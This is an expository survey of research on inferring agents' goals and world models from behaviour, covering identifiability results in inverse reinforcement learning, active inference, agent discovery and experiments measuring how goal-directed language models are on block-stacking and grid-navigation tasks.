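Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The algorithm still worked because their average failure rate was low. However, the researchers had built the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows only that the algorithm can recover an existing model. It does not show that agents trained without an explicit model will acquire one.

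### Relaxing the assumptions

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below 0.5. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could toss a coin between the red and blue buttons every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between getting cheese on r presses in a row and getting none on s presses in a row.

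The theorem holds even when the agent cannot fully observe its environment, including when every state looks the same. This shows less than it seems to, because the goals have no deadline and an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the lever as often as it needs to. The agent has to know the lever's probability only to choose the right button at the start, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. If the goals refer to the agent's observations instead of the true states, an agent can be perfect without knowing how its environment works. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

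Expecting the same failure rate at every depth is also unrealistic. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent that reacts only to its current state cannot keep its failure rate below any fixed level short of 1 as goals get longer. One reason is that small shortfalls multiply. An agent that does each step 99% as well as possible will complete a hundred steps only about 37% as often as the best agent.

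Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, so ignorance about one lever does not count against what the agent knows about another. For failure rates below 0.5, their error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, down to a level that depends on the failure rate. But their procedure needs the true probability as an input, so an observer can use it to check an agent's model against their own but not to learn about an unfamiliar environment.

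Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider agents that do not know which environment they are in. Suppose two mazes have identical forks, with cheese on the left in one and on the right in the other. A mouse that does well in both must reach the fork with some memory of which maze it entered. If it turns towards the cheese 90% of the time in each, the probability that its memory is in some set of states must differ by at least 0.8 between the mazes, because only its memory can make it choose differently. One bit of memory is enough for this, which is much less than a full predictive model.

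### Predicting an agent in new conditions

An observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do after its environment changes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can predict without knowing the agent's internal model. They assume that the agent chooses the best action according to its model, that the observer can measure the utility the agent is maximising, and that the model is right about the effects of the agent's actions in the original environment.

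In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is at a particular level, B always works and A works half the time. The system then has to treat patients who have taken a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level.

The observer knows what the system believes about the 40% who would have had this blood pressure anyway. They contribute 0.4 to B's success rate and 0.2 to A's, an advantage of 0.2 for B. Nobody has seen what happens to the other 60% at this blood pressure, so the system could believe anything about them, including that only A works or that only B does. B's total advantage, according to the system's model, can therefore be anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues give two models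 that fit all the original data and recommend opposite treatments:

| | A works for | B works for | System chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| Fixed blood pressure, one model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Fixed blood pressure, rival model | 80% | 40% | A |

The observer can predict the system's choice if the new conditions are similar enough to the old ones. If 90% of the original patients had had this blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, B's advantage would be between 0.35 and 0.55, and the observer could be sure that the system would choose B.

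Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. The next table shows the range for B's advantage in the original example.

| What the observer can assume | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| The system's beliefs about the original patients are exactly right | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Those beliefs may be slightly wrong (a total variation distance of up to 0.1) | −0.55 | 0.88 |
| The system has its own idea of success, which is met in at least 90% of the cases that the observer counts as successes | −0.64 | 0.82 |
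| The system's idea of success may have nothing to do with the observer's | −1 | 1 |

The range is also −1 to 1 if the system learns that something about its patients has changed but not how. In that case, no amount of data from the original environment rules out either treatment.

The theorem about capable agents concerns new goals in the same environment, so these limits do not contradict it. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a new environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Transition probabilities can show how often a treatment is followed by both a certain blood pressure and recovery, but not whether the blood pressure affects the recovery. An observer could extract all these probabilities from the medical system and still not know which treatment it would choose after the second drug.

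The ranges are worst cases because they allow for any model that fits the data, however strange. An observer who knows something about which factors cause which can rule out some of these models. Observing the agent in several environments also narrows the ranges.

### Active inference and preferences as predictions

Most of this work treats an agent's goal and its predictive model as separate. Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, separates them less sharply by describing preferences as a kind of prior belief. In this theory, a mouse that wants cheese expects to find it and acts to make that expectation come true.

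In the simplest case, where the agent observes everything that matters, it chooses the policy that makes its predicted outcomes most similar to its preferred ones. The theory measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \sum_o Q(o \mid \pi)\,\log\frac{Q(o \mid \pi)}{P(o)}$$

Here Q(o | π) is the probability the agent's model assigns to outcome o under policy π, and P(o) is the probability of o in the agent's preferences. Suppose a mouse's preferences give cheese a probability of 0.9. The mouse would find cheese half the time by turning at random, which gives a gap of 0.51. Following its unreliable sense of smell would raise that to 80% and reduce the gap to 0.04, so the mouse follows the smell.

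But a policy that always found cheese would have a gap of 0.11, so this mouse would rather succeed 80% of the time than every time. An ordinary utility maximiser that liked cheese would never have this preference. The preference disappears if the preferred probability of cheese is very close to 1, but the example shows that matching a prediction is different from getting as much of something as possible.

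Critics object that the theory blurs the difference between belief and desire. When a mouse expects cheese and finds none, it should change its belief, but it can go on wanting cheese. If wanting cheese were an ordinary prediction, the mouse could satisfy itself by learning to expect an empty maze. Supporters can reply that the theory keeps Q and P separate, and that only Q has to change with the evidence. This avoids the problem but brings back the old distinction, with P as the desire and Q as the belief. An observer of the mouse that walks away from cheese still has to infer both from one pattern of behaviour.

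Friston and his colleagues use the theory to distinguish three kinds of behaviour. Reactive behaviour follows a fixed or learned rule, as a thermostat does. They call behaviour "sentient" if it depends on predicting the consequences of actions, and "intentional" if the agent also works backwards from a chosen end state. Their simulations suggest that when networks of living neurons learn to play the video game Pong, their behaviour is sentient in this sense but not intentional. These labels are controversial, partly because even sophisticated reinforcement learning counts as reactive.

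They also describe the neurons as learning without reward or reinforcement. The neurons received unpredictable electrical stimulation when they missed the ball and predictable stimulation when they hit it. If this stimulation changed how often the neurons hit the ball, it was reinforcement or punishment in the behavioural sense, whatever the mechanism.

### Finding agents in raw data

All the methods so far start with an agent that someone has already picked out. Gunnar Zarncke has proposed a way to find agents in unlabelled data, such as thousands of columns of numbers from a simulated world. He calls it unsupervised agent discovery.

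The proposal relies on the idea of a Markov blanket, a boundary made up of the variables through which an agent senses and acts. If the boundary is in the right place, everything inside affects everything outside only by passing through it. Someone who knows the current state of the inside and the boundary should therefore find that what happens next on the inside reveals almost nothing more about what happens next on the outside:

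$$\text{MI}(\text{inside}_{t+1};\ \text{outside}_{t+1} \mid \text{inside}_t,\ \text{sensors}_t,\ \text{actions}_t) \le \varepsilon$$

MI is mutual information, which measures how much information one set of variables gives about another. The small allowance ε is needed because no real boundary is perfect.

Zarncke's program discards variables that hardly change, groups the rest by how much information they share, and tests whether each group has such a boundary. If the test fails, the program tries again with fewer groups. He tested it on simple simulated machines in a shared environment. The program tended to merge machines that interacted closely into a single agent. It also tended to merge machines that always did the same thing, such as separate solar panels responding to the same sunlight, and it misclassified variables that rarely changed.

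Zarncke also suggests how to study an agent once the program has found it, although he has not implemented this yet. An internal variable counts as memory if its past values help to predict the agent's next internal state, even when the rest of the agent's current state is known. If part of one agent's memory helps to predict what another agent will do, the first agent has a model of the second. Zarncke would then use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate each agent's goals, although several goals may explain the same behaviour equally well.

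The method does not yet work on real data, and the number of possible groupings grows very quickly with the number of variables. An unrecorded common cause could also lead the method to put a boundary in the wrong place. Kenton and colleagues avoid some of these problems by changing the environment and watching what adapts, an approach Zarncke agrees is promising. A boundary is much weaker evidence of a goal than adaptation. For example, a thermostat could pass the boundary test, although it is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

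## Proofs about which goals behaviour can reveal

Zarncke plans to estimate agents' goals by inverse reinforcement learning, but many goals can explain the same behaviour, even if the observer knows the agent's whole policy and exactly how its environment works. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the late 1990s. Later proofs show which goals an observer cannot tell apart and what extra information would distinguish them.

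### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

Take any policy π that always chooses the same action in the same state. It is the best possible policy for this reward function:

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A mouse that always turns left maximises a reward for turning left. A constant reward also fits this behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good.

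These trivial functions matter in a debate about coherence arguments, the arguments that agents with inconsistent preferences will end up worse off by their own standards. Suppose a creature would pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, a cherry for a banana, or an apple for a cherry. A trader could offer it three swaps in a row that leave it with the fruit it started with and three fewer pennies. Agents that avoid such losses act as if they were maximising expected utility, which some people took as a reason to expect advanced AI to be goal-directed.

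Shah replied that maximising *some* utility function rules out no behaviour at all. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, from the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of a creature that just twitches, and so maximises a utility function that returns 1 for whatever it actually does. Even the creature with the fruit might be maximising utility, if it likes going round in circles. A defender of coherence arguments can answer that evolution and AI training select for results, and so tend to eliminate creatures with such tastes. But this answer depends on where agents come from, which their behaviour alone does not establish.

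One remedy is to restrict which outcomes the utility function can depend on. If it depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, always turning left is optimal only for a mouse that is indifferent to cheese. The mouse's behaviour can then refute the claim that it cares about cheese and is maximising a utility function over it. However, the observer may exclude the real goal. A mouse that wants to be at the left end will look as if it wants nothing. A utility function over final results also cannot describe someone who cares how a result comes about, such as a player who wants to win without cheating.

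The other remedy is to penalise complicated goals, as Kosoy's measure does. This excludes contrived functions, but a constant function is simpler than any other, so the observer must also require the goal to predict something. The penalty also counts against agents whose goals really are complicated.

### Many rewards for one optimal policy

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out exactly which rewards fit an optimal policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). If the reward depends only on the agent's state, the policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

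$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here R lists the reward for each state, and P_a and P_π give the probabilities of moving between states under action a and under the policy. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value a reward keeps if it comes one step later. The condition holds when no action has a positive advantage, meaning that the agent could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy.

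Suppose a mouse in a row of three cells always walks to the right-hand cell and stays there. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the right-hand cell is worth 1 per step, this behaviour is optimal as long as the middle cell is worth at most 1 and the left-hand cell at most 0.9 plus a tenth of the middle cell's value. Values of (0, 0, 1), (0.8, 0, 1) and (−5, −5, 1) therefore all fit the mouse's behaviour.

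Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed actions better than the next-best ones by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This gives a definite answer, but not necessarily the agent's actual reward.

### Potential-based shaping

Rewards can also look completely different and still favour the same behaviour. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied changes of the form

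$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s′ is the state that the action leads to. The function Φ, called a potential, gives each state any number the observer likes, except that it must be 0 once a trial has ended.

Suppose a mouse starts in a cell far from the cheese and can walk to a cell next to the cheese. Eating the cheese gives a reward of 1 and ends the trial. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 2 in the far cell and 5 in the near one.

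| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the far cell | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 |
| Far cell to near cell | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 |
| Stay in the near cell | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| Near cell to far cell | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2 |
| Eat the cheese | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 |

Going straight to the cheese is still the best policy, even though someone who read the last column might conclude that the mouse loves approaching cheese and hates eating it. Going straight there earns 2.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −1.1, while staying in the far cell forever earns −2. Under the original reward, these policies earn 0.9 and 0. The new reward lowers every policy's total by exactly 2, the potential of the starting cell, because all the later potentials cancel out.

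Calculating a drive does not help, because subtracting the baseline also removes the 2, so the mouse has the same drive towards both totals. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any change to the reward other than shaping or multiplying by a positive number can alter the best policy, unless the observer assumes more about the environment.

### What different kinds of data leave hidden

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what an observer cannot learn about a reward, even with unlimited data from one environment. Some of its results concern Boltzmann-rational agents, which make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more reward. Others concern people who say which of two histories of behaviour they prefer.

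| Data | What stays hidden |
|---|---|
| The best actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| How often a Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action | Shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results |
| Error-free comparisons of complete histories | At least the units of the reward, some kinds of shaping, and rewards for moves that can never come up |
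| Comparisons of any pieces of history, with Boltzmann-distributed errors | Only rewards for impossible moves |

Errors can make data more informative. A perfectly rational mouse that prefers cheddar to brie will always choose cheddar, however small the difference in value. A Boltzmann-rational mouse with β = 1 chooses cheddar 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more than brie, and 95% of the time if it is worth 3 more. An observer can work out the difference in value from this mouse's choices, but only if they know β and the pattern of errors.

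An action can also have the same average reward under different goals, so an agent's choice may not reveal what it wants. Suppose a mouse presses a lever that gives cheese half the time and nothing otherwise, instead of a button that always gives sugar worth 0.3. The mouse might value cheese at 1 and an empty tray at 0, or the reverse, and the lever is worth 0.5 on average either way. If someone repairs the lever so that it gives cheese 90% of the time, its average value rises to 0.9 if the mouse wants cheese but falls to 0.1 if it wants an empty tray. The mouse should switch to sugar only in the second case.

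Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a method of learning rewards can't detect such differences, the reward it learns could take any value for actions whose effects have changed. The result holds only if the reward can depend on where an action leads. The ambiguity is often harmless if one only wants the best policy for the original environment.

Goals are even harder to infer when agents discount the future inconsistently. A person may prefer one chocolate now to two tomorrow, but prefer two in 31 days to one in 30. Hyperbolic discounting, which produces this pattern, describes people better than a constant discount factor does. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the behaviour of such agents generally does not reveal enough about their rewards to identify the best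 policy for them.

### Rational agents and their opposites

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. A pair fits the behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the agent's policy.

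Any reward then fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For a mouse that always follows the smell of cheese, these pairs all work:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Choose the best action | Cheese is good |
| Choose the worst action | Cheese is bad |
| Follow the smell, whatever the reward | Nothing matters |
| Choose the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step that follows the smell |

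Every agent has a pair like the one in the second row. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to any reward R as p would respond to −R. Applying −p to −R reverses the goal twice, so the pair (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R) in every situation, and new mazes cannot separate the two explanations. Putting cheese right in front of the mouse helps to separate its beliefs from its desires, but it cannot separate these explanations either, because a mouse that hated cheese and always chose the worst option would also eat it.

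This matters to anyone who wants to help the mouse. If cheese is worth either +1 or −1 to the mouse, and no cheese is worth 0, someone who always gives it cheese might leave it 1 worse off than if they had given it none. Tossing a coin to decide reduces the worst expected loss to 0.5, the lowest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that if the reward could be anything, every policy risks at least half of the greatest possible loss.

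### Whether simplicity settles it

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by program length, as Kosoy does, and argue that preferring simpler theories does not help to identify goals from behaviour.

Suppose the simplest planner and reward that fit the mouse's behaviour together take 1,000 bits to describe. A program can run the planner on the reward to get the policy, then use a few more instructions to turn the policy into one of the trivial explanations in the last two rows of the table. If those instructions take 20 bits, the trivial explanation takes at most 1,020 bits. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so the opposite explanation is about as simple as the original. Counting computing time as well as length does not change the result much.

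Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complicated than the trivial ones, because it has to specify which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes. Experimenters have found, for example, that the last digits of people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for chocolate and wine. A reasonable explanation has to include how much this influence distorts each choice. The trivial explanations don't need this detail because they treat no choice as a mistake. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds.

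This part of the argument is weaker, and they acknowledge that it is mostly qualitative. A reasonable explanation could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, just as the laws of physics may be the shortest way to produce a long record of events. Nobody has yet found a simple method for identifying people's goals, but that is not strong evidence that the trivial explanations are simpler.

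The argument from opposite goals still holds despite this objection, but explanations that are about equally simple need not be equally likely. If reversing the planner and reward adds ten bits, the usual weighting makes the reversed explanation about a thousand times less likely. However, this advantage depends on the programming language, and a language with equally short commands for "choose the best" and "choose the worst" might give none. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by Armstrong, adds that no data can change the odds between two theories that make identical predictions. This is harmless in physics, where either theory can be used to make the predictions, but the choice between theories of preferences determines whether a helper should provide cheese or take it away.

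The comparative definition of a drive avoids the problem because it does not depend on what the mouse wants in this deeper sense. The mouse has a drive of 0.5 towards cheese under all four explanations. Natural selection does not favour any of the four either, since the mouse behaves the same way under each and so has the same number of offspring.

### Adding assumptions about rationality

People constantly infer each other's goals and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring goals is hopeless, because researchers could build some of these assumptions into their methods.

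The most common assumption is that the agent is Boltzmann-rational. This excludes the mouse that always chooses the worst option, but it also treats any repeated mistake as a preference. Someone who forgets an umbrella every rainy day will seem to prefer getting wet. Other methods allow for particular biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, and estimate their strength along with the person's goals. Their accuracy depends on the list of biases. Skalse and Abate (2024) say in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the true relationship between people's preferences and behaviour is practically impossible to capture fully in a simple model.

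*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that how much behaviour reveals about an agent's reward function depends on what the observer can assume about the agent. If the observer knows only that the agent is learning to act well, meaning that its average shortfall disappears over time, its behaviour reveals the best action in each state and, in general, nothing more. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational, the observer can estimate the whole reward function, and the accuracy depends on how often the agent visits each state. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent must know the exact value of every action, including those it rarely takes, which is unrealistic for people.

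An observer could also look inside the agent. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob is playing as if his is even stronger, and she calls his bet. She might want the money and expect to win, judging by the cards. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose, judging by his confidence. If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The observer would still have to work out what the program's variables stood for, which is much harder with a brain.

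### Choosing the environments

An observer who can assume that the agent is rational can learn much more by experimenting. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes differences between reward functions that no experiment could reveal from those that a particular experiment fails to reveal. Adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, never changes what an agent does, so rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) represent the same goal on different scales.

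An observer can test everything else by experiment. In one example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might also like a square y, but less. The observer can block the way to x and see whether the agent goes to y, then vary the distances. If the agent chooses y once x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, this shows roughly how much it values each.

If the observer can make any action lead anywhere, with any probability, a simple procedure finds the whole reward function:

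1. Let the agent choose between pairs of states until the best and worst states are known.
2. For each other state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst.
3. Adjust the odds of each gamble, halving the range of possible values each time.

Suppose cheddar is best for a mouse and an empty cage is worst. If the mouse would swap brie for a 65% chance of cheddar but not for a 55% chance, brie is worth between 0.55 and 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer can test many states in the same experiment, so about 24 experiments are enough to find the values of 100 states to within 0.001.

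Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only add walls to a 10-by-10 maze. The agent's reward was 10 in one square, 1 in five others and 0 in the rest. With the best single maze they found, the largest error in the estimated rewards was still more than 5. It was effective to use a series of mazes, choosing each one to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

These results require an agent that acts optimally in every new environment, so it must understand each one immediately. Its reward must stay the same throughout and depend only on which state it is in. This excludes shaped rewards like those in the cheese example, which depend on both where the mouse is and where it goes. If the mouse always chose the worst option, the procedure would infer the reverse of its actual preferences without any sign of error.

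### Comparing several agents

An observer who cannot design environments may still be able to identify a goal by comparing agents that share it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that two such agents can be enough if they have different discount factors or live in sufficiently different environments.

A mouse with a discount factor of 0.9 goes to the cheese under either column of the table, so watching it doesn't reveal which reward it has. A less patient mouse, with a discount factor of 0.5, would behave differently under the two rewards. Under the original reward, it also goes to the cheese. Under the shaped reward, it would walk to the near cell and stay there, because staying gives a total reward of −(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = −1, while eating the cheese gives −4.

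Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for when this works. Each agent's behaviour leaves one unknown number per state, the total reward the agent expects from there, so two agents and |S| states give 2|S| unknowns. Because both agents share a reward function, their behaviour gives linear equations linking these unknowns. The observer can recover the reward, up to an added constant, if and only if the matrix of equations has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that 2|S| − 1 of the equations are independent.

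Their agents follow a known pattern of randomness, and the observer knows their policies and the effects of their actions exactly. If the observer has to estimate those effects from data, small errors can change the rank, so the test can give a wrong answer.

Some rewards cannot be identified however many agents the observer compares. If mice enjoy sunny days but cannot affect the weather, the sunshine adds the same amount of reward to every policy. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward function is never identifiable when the environment contains a variable that, like the weather in this example, changes independently of everything else. They also give conditions under which a reward that fits two agents leads to the best policy in a third environment even if it is not the agents' true reward, so an observer may not need the full function. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*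 (2026) similarly looks for a reward under which one player's best responses in a game are approximately the same as under that player's true reward.

### Whether a reference frame is arbitrary

All of these results depend on choices the observer makes before looking at any behaviour. Abel and colleagues argue that the same is true of agency in general. They start from a common definition: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. In their view, each of these four properties depends on a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

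Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick illustrates the choice of boundary, since the stick might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Kenton and colleagues found that whether something is the source of its own actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes. A fixed policy counts as adaptive if the observer looks at how its actions change with its inputs, but not if the observer looks for changes in the policy itself.

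Abel and colleagues base their argument about goals on the ambiguity of rewards. A broken thermostat that always gives the same output can be described as aiming to set the room to 20°, and a rock as aiming to convince everyone that it is a rock. Deciding which goals are meaningful requires a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or useful explanations, and they call the choice of principle arbitrary.

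But a measure can be relative without being arbitrary. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one figure into the other. Observers can convert some drives in the same way. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time has a drive of 0.3 when the baseline is turning at random, which succeeds half the time, and 0.8 when the baseline is staying put, which never succeeds. Observers can't convert a drive towards one outcome into a drive towards another, because the mouse's drive towards cheese gives them no information about its drive towards the left end of the corridor.

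Evidence can also count against a choice of goal. If someone opens a window, a working thermostat turns on the heating and the broken one does not, so the goal of keeping the room at 20° predicts only the working thermostat's behaviour. Abel and colleagues mention Dennett's criterion of usefulness as one way to choose a frame, but leave open whether it is the right one. The criterion gives us good reason to credit only the working thermostat with this goal. However, it does not distinguish a cheese-lover that acts rationally from a cheese-hater that always chooses the worst option, since both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

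Some theorists prefer to derive the goal from how a system is physically organised. *A Matter of Time* (2026) starts from the fact that living things have to keep rebuilding parts that decay, each over its own timescale. It defines goal-directedness as maintenance that favours the organism's continued viability. Observers have to state their timescale, but they no longer choose the goal freely, and experiments can test their claims. The theory would still have to account for Pacific salmon, which swim home to spawn and then die.

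## Experiments on language models

A language model is in some ways easier to study than a rat. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point, change one detail of its surroundings, and sometimes examine its internal activity. They can also write a goal into the prompt, the text that gives the model its instructions. The model may not pursue that goal fully, so some experiments measure how fully it does. Other experiments look for preferences that nobody put in the prompt.

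### Stacking blocks

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models worked in a text-based world containing three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but every reading had a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height. Each model attempted four tasks 30 times, and separate subtasks tested the abilities each task required.

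| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as nearly equal as possible | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, then build the towers | The same three, and building a specified pair of towers |
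| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights at the start | All five |

In the last two tasks, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each reply from the environment had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

To estimate how well a model could do on the first task, the researchers simulated 10,000 attempts. Each simulation took a set of blocks, added an error to every true height, and stacked the two blocks that then seemed tallest. The errors came from the subtask in which the model only had to estimate a height. The model's score is its capability ratio, the share of the possible improvement over chance that it achieved. Suppose the blocks are 10, 9 and 8 cm tall, so two blocks chosen at random make an average tower of 18 cm. If the simulated towers average 18.9 cm and the model's real towers average 18.6 cm, its score is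 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67.

Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they seemed to fall slightly short when they had to measure the blocks themselves. Every model took fewer readings of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. A model that reads a 9 cm block and an 8 cm block once each will rank them wrongly about 20% of the time, but averaging nine readings of each reduces this to less than 1%. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, noted that it should probably take more readings, and built its towers without doing so.

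Goal-directedness scores differ from ordinary performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when the towers were specified for them, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they scored lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes in the larger task, but no more than their results on the subtasks predicted.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Two further tests produced similar rankings, with exceptions among the Gemini models. One tested whether a model would rebuild a fallen tower, and the other counted how many measurements a model made when measuring was its only task. These results suggest that goal-directedness may be a fairly stable property of a model. But all the tasks took place in one small world and shared several subtasks, and Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds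 of tasks in dozens of settings.

The researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the information-gathering task and told it either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it still did much worse than its abilities allowed. They tried this on only one model and one task.

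A model might also do worse on a larger task because it handles long texts badly. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the work themselves, so difficulty with long texts did not fully explain their worse performance on the larger task.

The method also assumes that a model knows how to combine the subtasks. The models' written reasoning suggests that they almost always knew how, although they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best one. Finally, the method assumes that a small task takes less motivation than a large one, because it misses any ability that a model does not use in the subtasks either.

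A low score may also reflect a competing goal. Developers may have trained the models to give short answers or finish quickly, and a model that balances this against precision would take fewer readings. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. They also left out models trained to reason at length, because these often invented the environment's replies. The scores are therefore weak evidence about more recent models.

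### Finding a way through grids

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI whose internal activity anyone can examine. The model received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. Its moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids (7 by 7 squares) and 79% of the time on grids of 15 by 15. It made no mistakes on grids without internal walls, but only 67% of its moves were optimal in the densest mazes.

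Any agent with limited abilities would do worse on harder grids, so the researchers also changed the grids in ways that kept them equally hard. They reflected and rotated the grids, swapped rows with columns, and exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's success or accuracy in 300 pairs of grids. A model that merely favoured one direction, like the mouse that always turns left, would have failed this test.

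Other grids contained keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. The 75% figure is less striking than it looks because only about 3% of the model's moves were non-optimal, and a random step brings an agent closer to any given square up to half the time.

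A third kind of grid had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. If a model that ignored the key would take each path half the time, this one had a drive of about 0.17 towards the key. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% on matching grids without a key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. The prompt may have contributed, since it explained how keys work and stressed that the model must pick one up before opening a door.

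The researchers also hid the parts of the grid that the model had not yet come near. GPT-OSS-20B then retraced its steps needlessly, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much more capable model, made the same mistakes apart from walking into walls. The researchers left these grids out of the main study because they could not tell whether the mistakes came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

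### Comparing the model's moves with its own map

A wrong move can be sensible if the model's representation of the grid is inaccurate. To find out how GPT-OSS-20B represented the grid, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. The probes predicted whether each square contained the model, the goal, a wall or open space. The researchers call the resulting picture a cognitive map, Tolman's term for what rats learn about mazes.

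The best probe was correct about 70% to 76% of the time. It rarely missed the squares that contained the model and the goal, but it often gave the same labels to neighbouring squares. Its single best guess for each position was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. It was worse at locating walls.

The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 83% of the model's moves were optimal on these maps. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

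This is plausible, but about 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, slightly more than on the decoded map. The probe must therefore have missed information that the model was using. The 58% would be easier to interpret next to a baseline, such as the share of wrong moves that would be right on a map with random errors of the same size. When the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal, the decoded map fitted the moves better than the real grid did, but allowing more positions makes more moves count as right whatever the model is doing.

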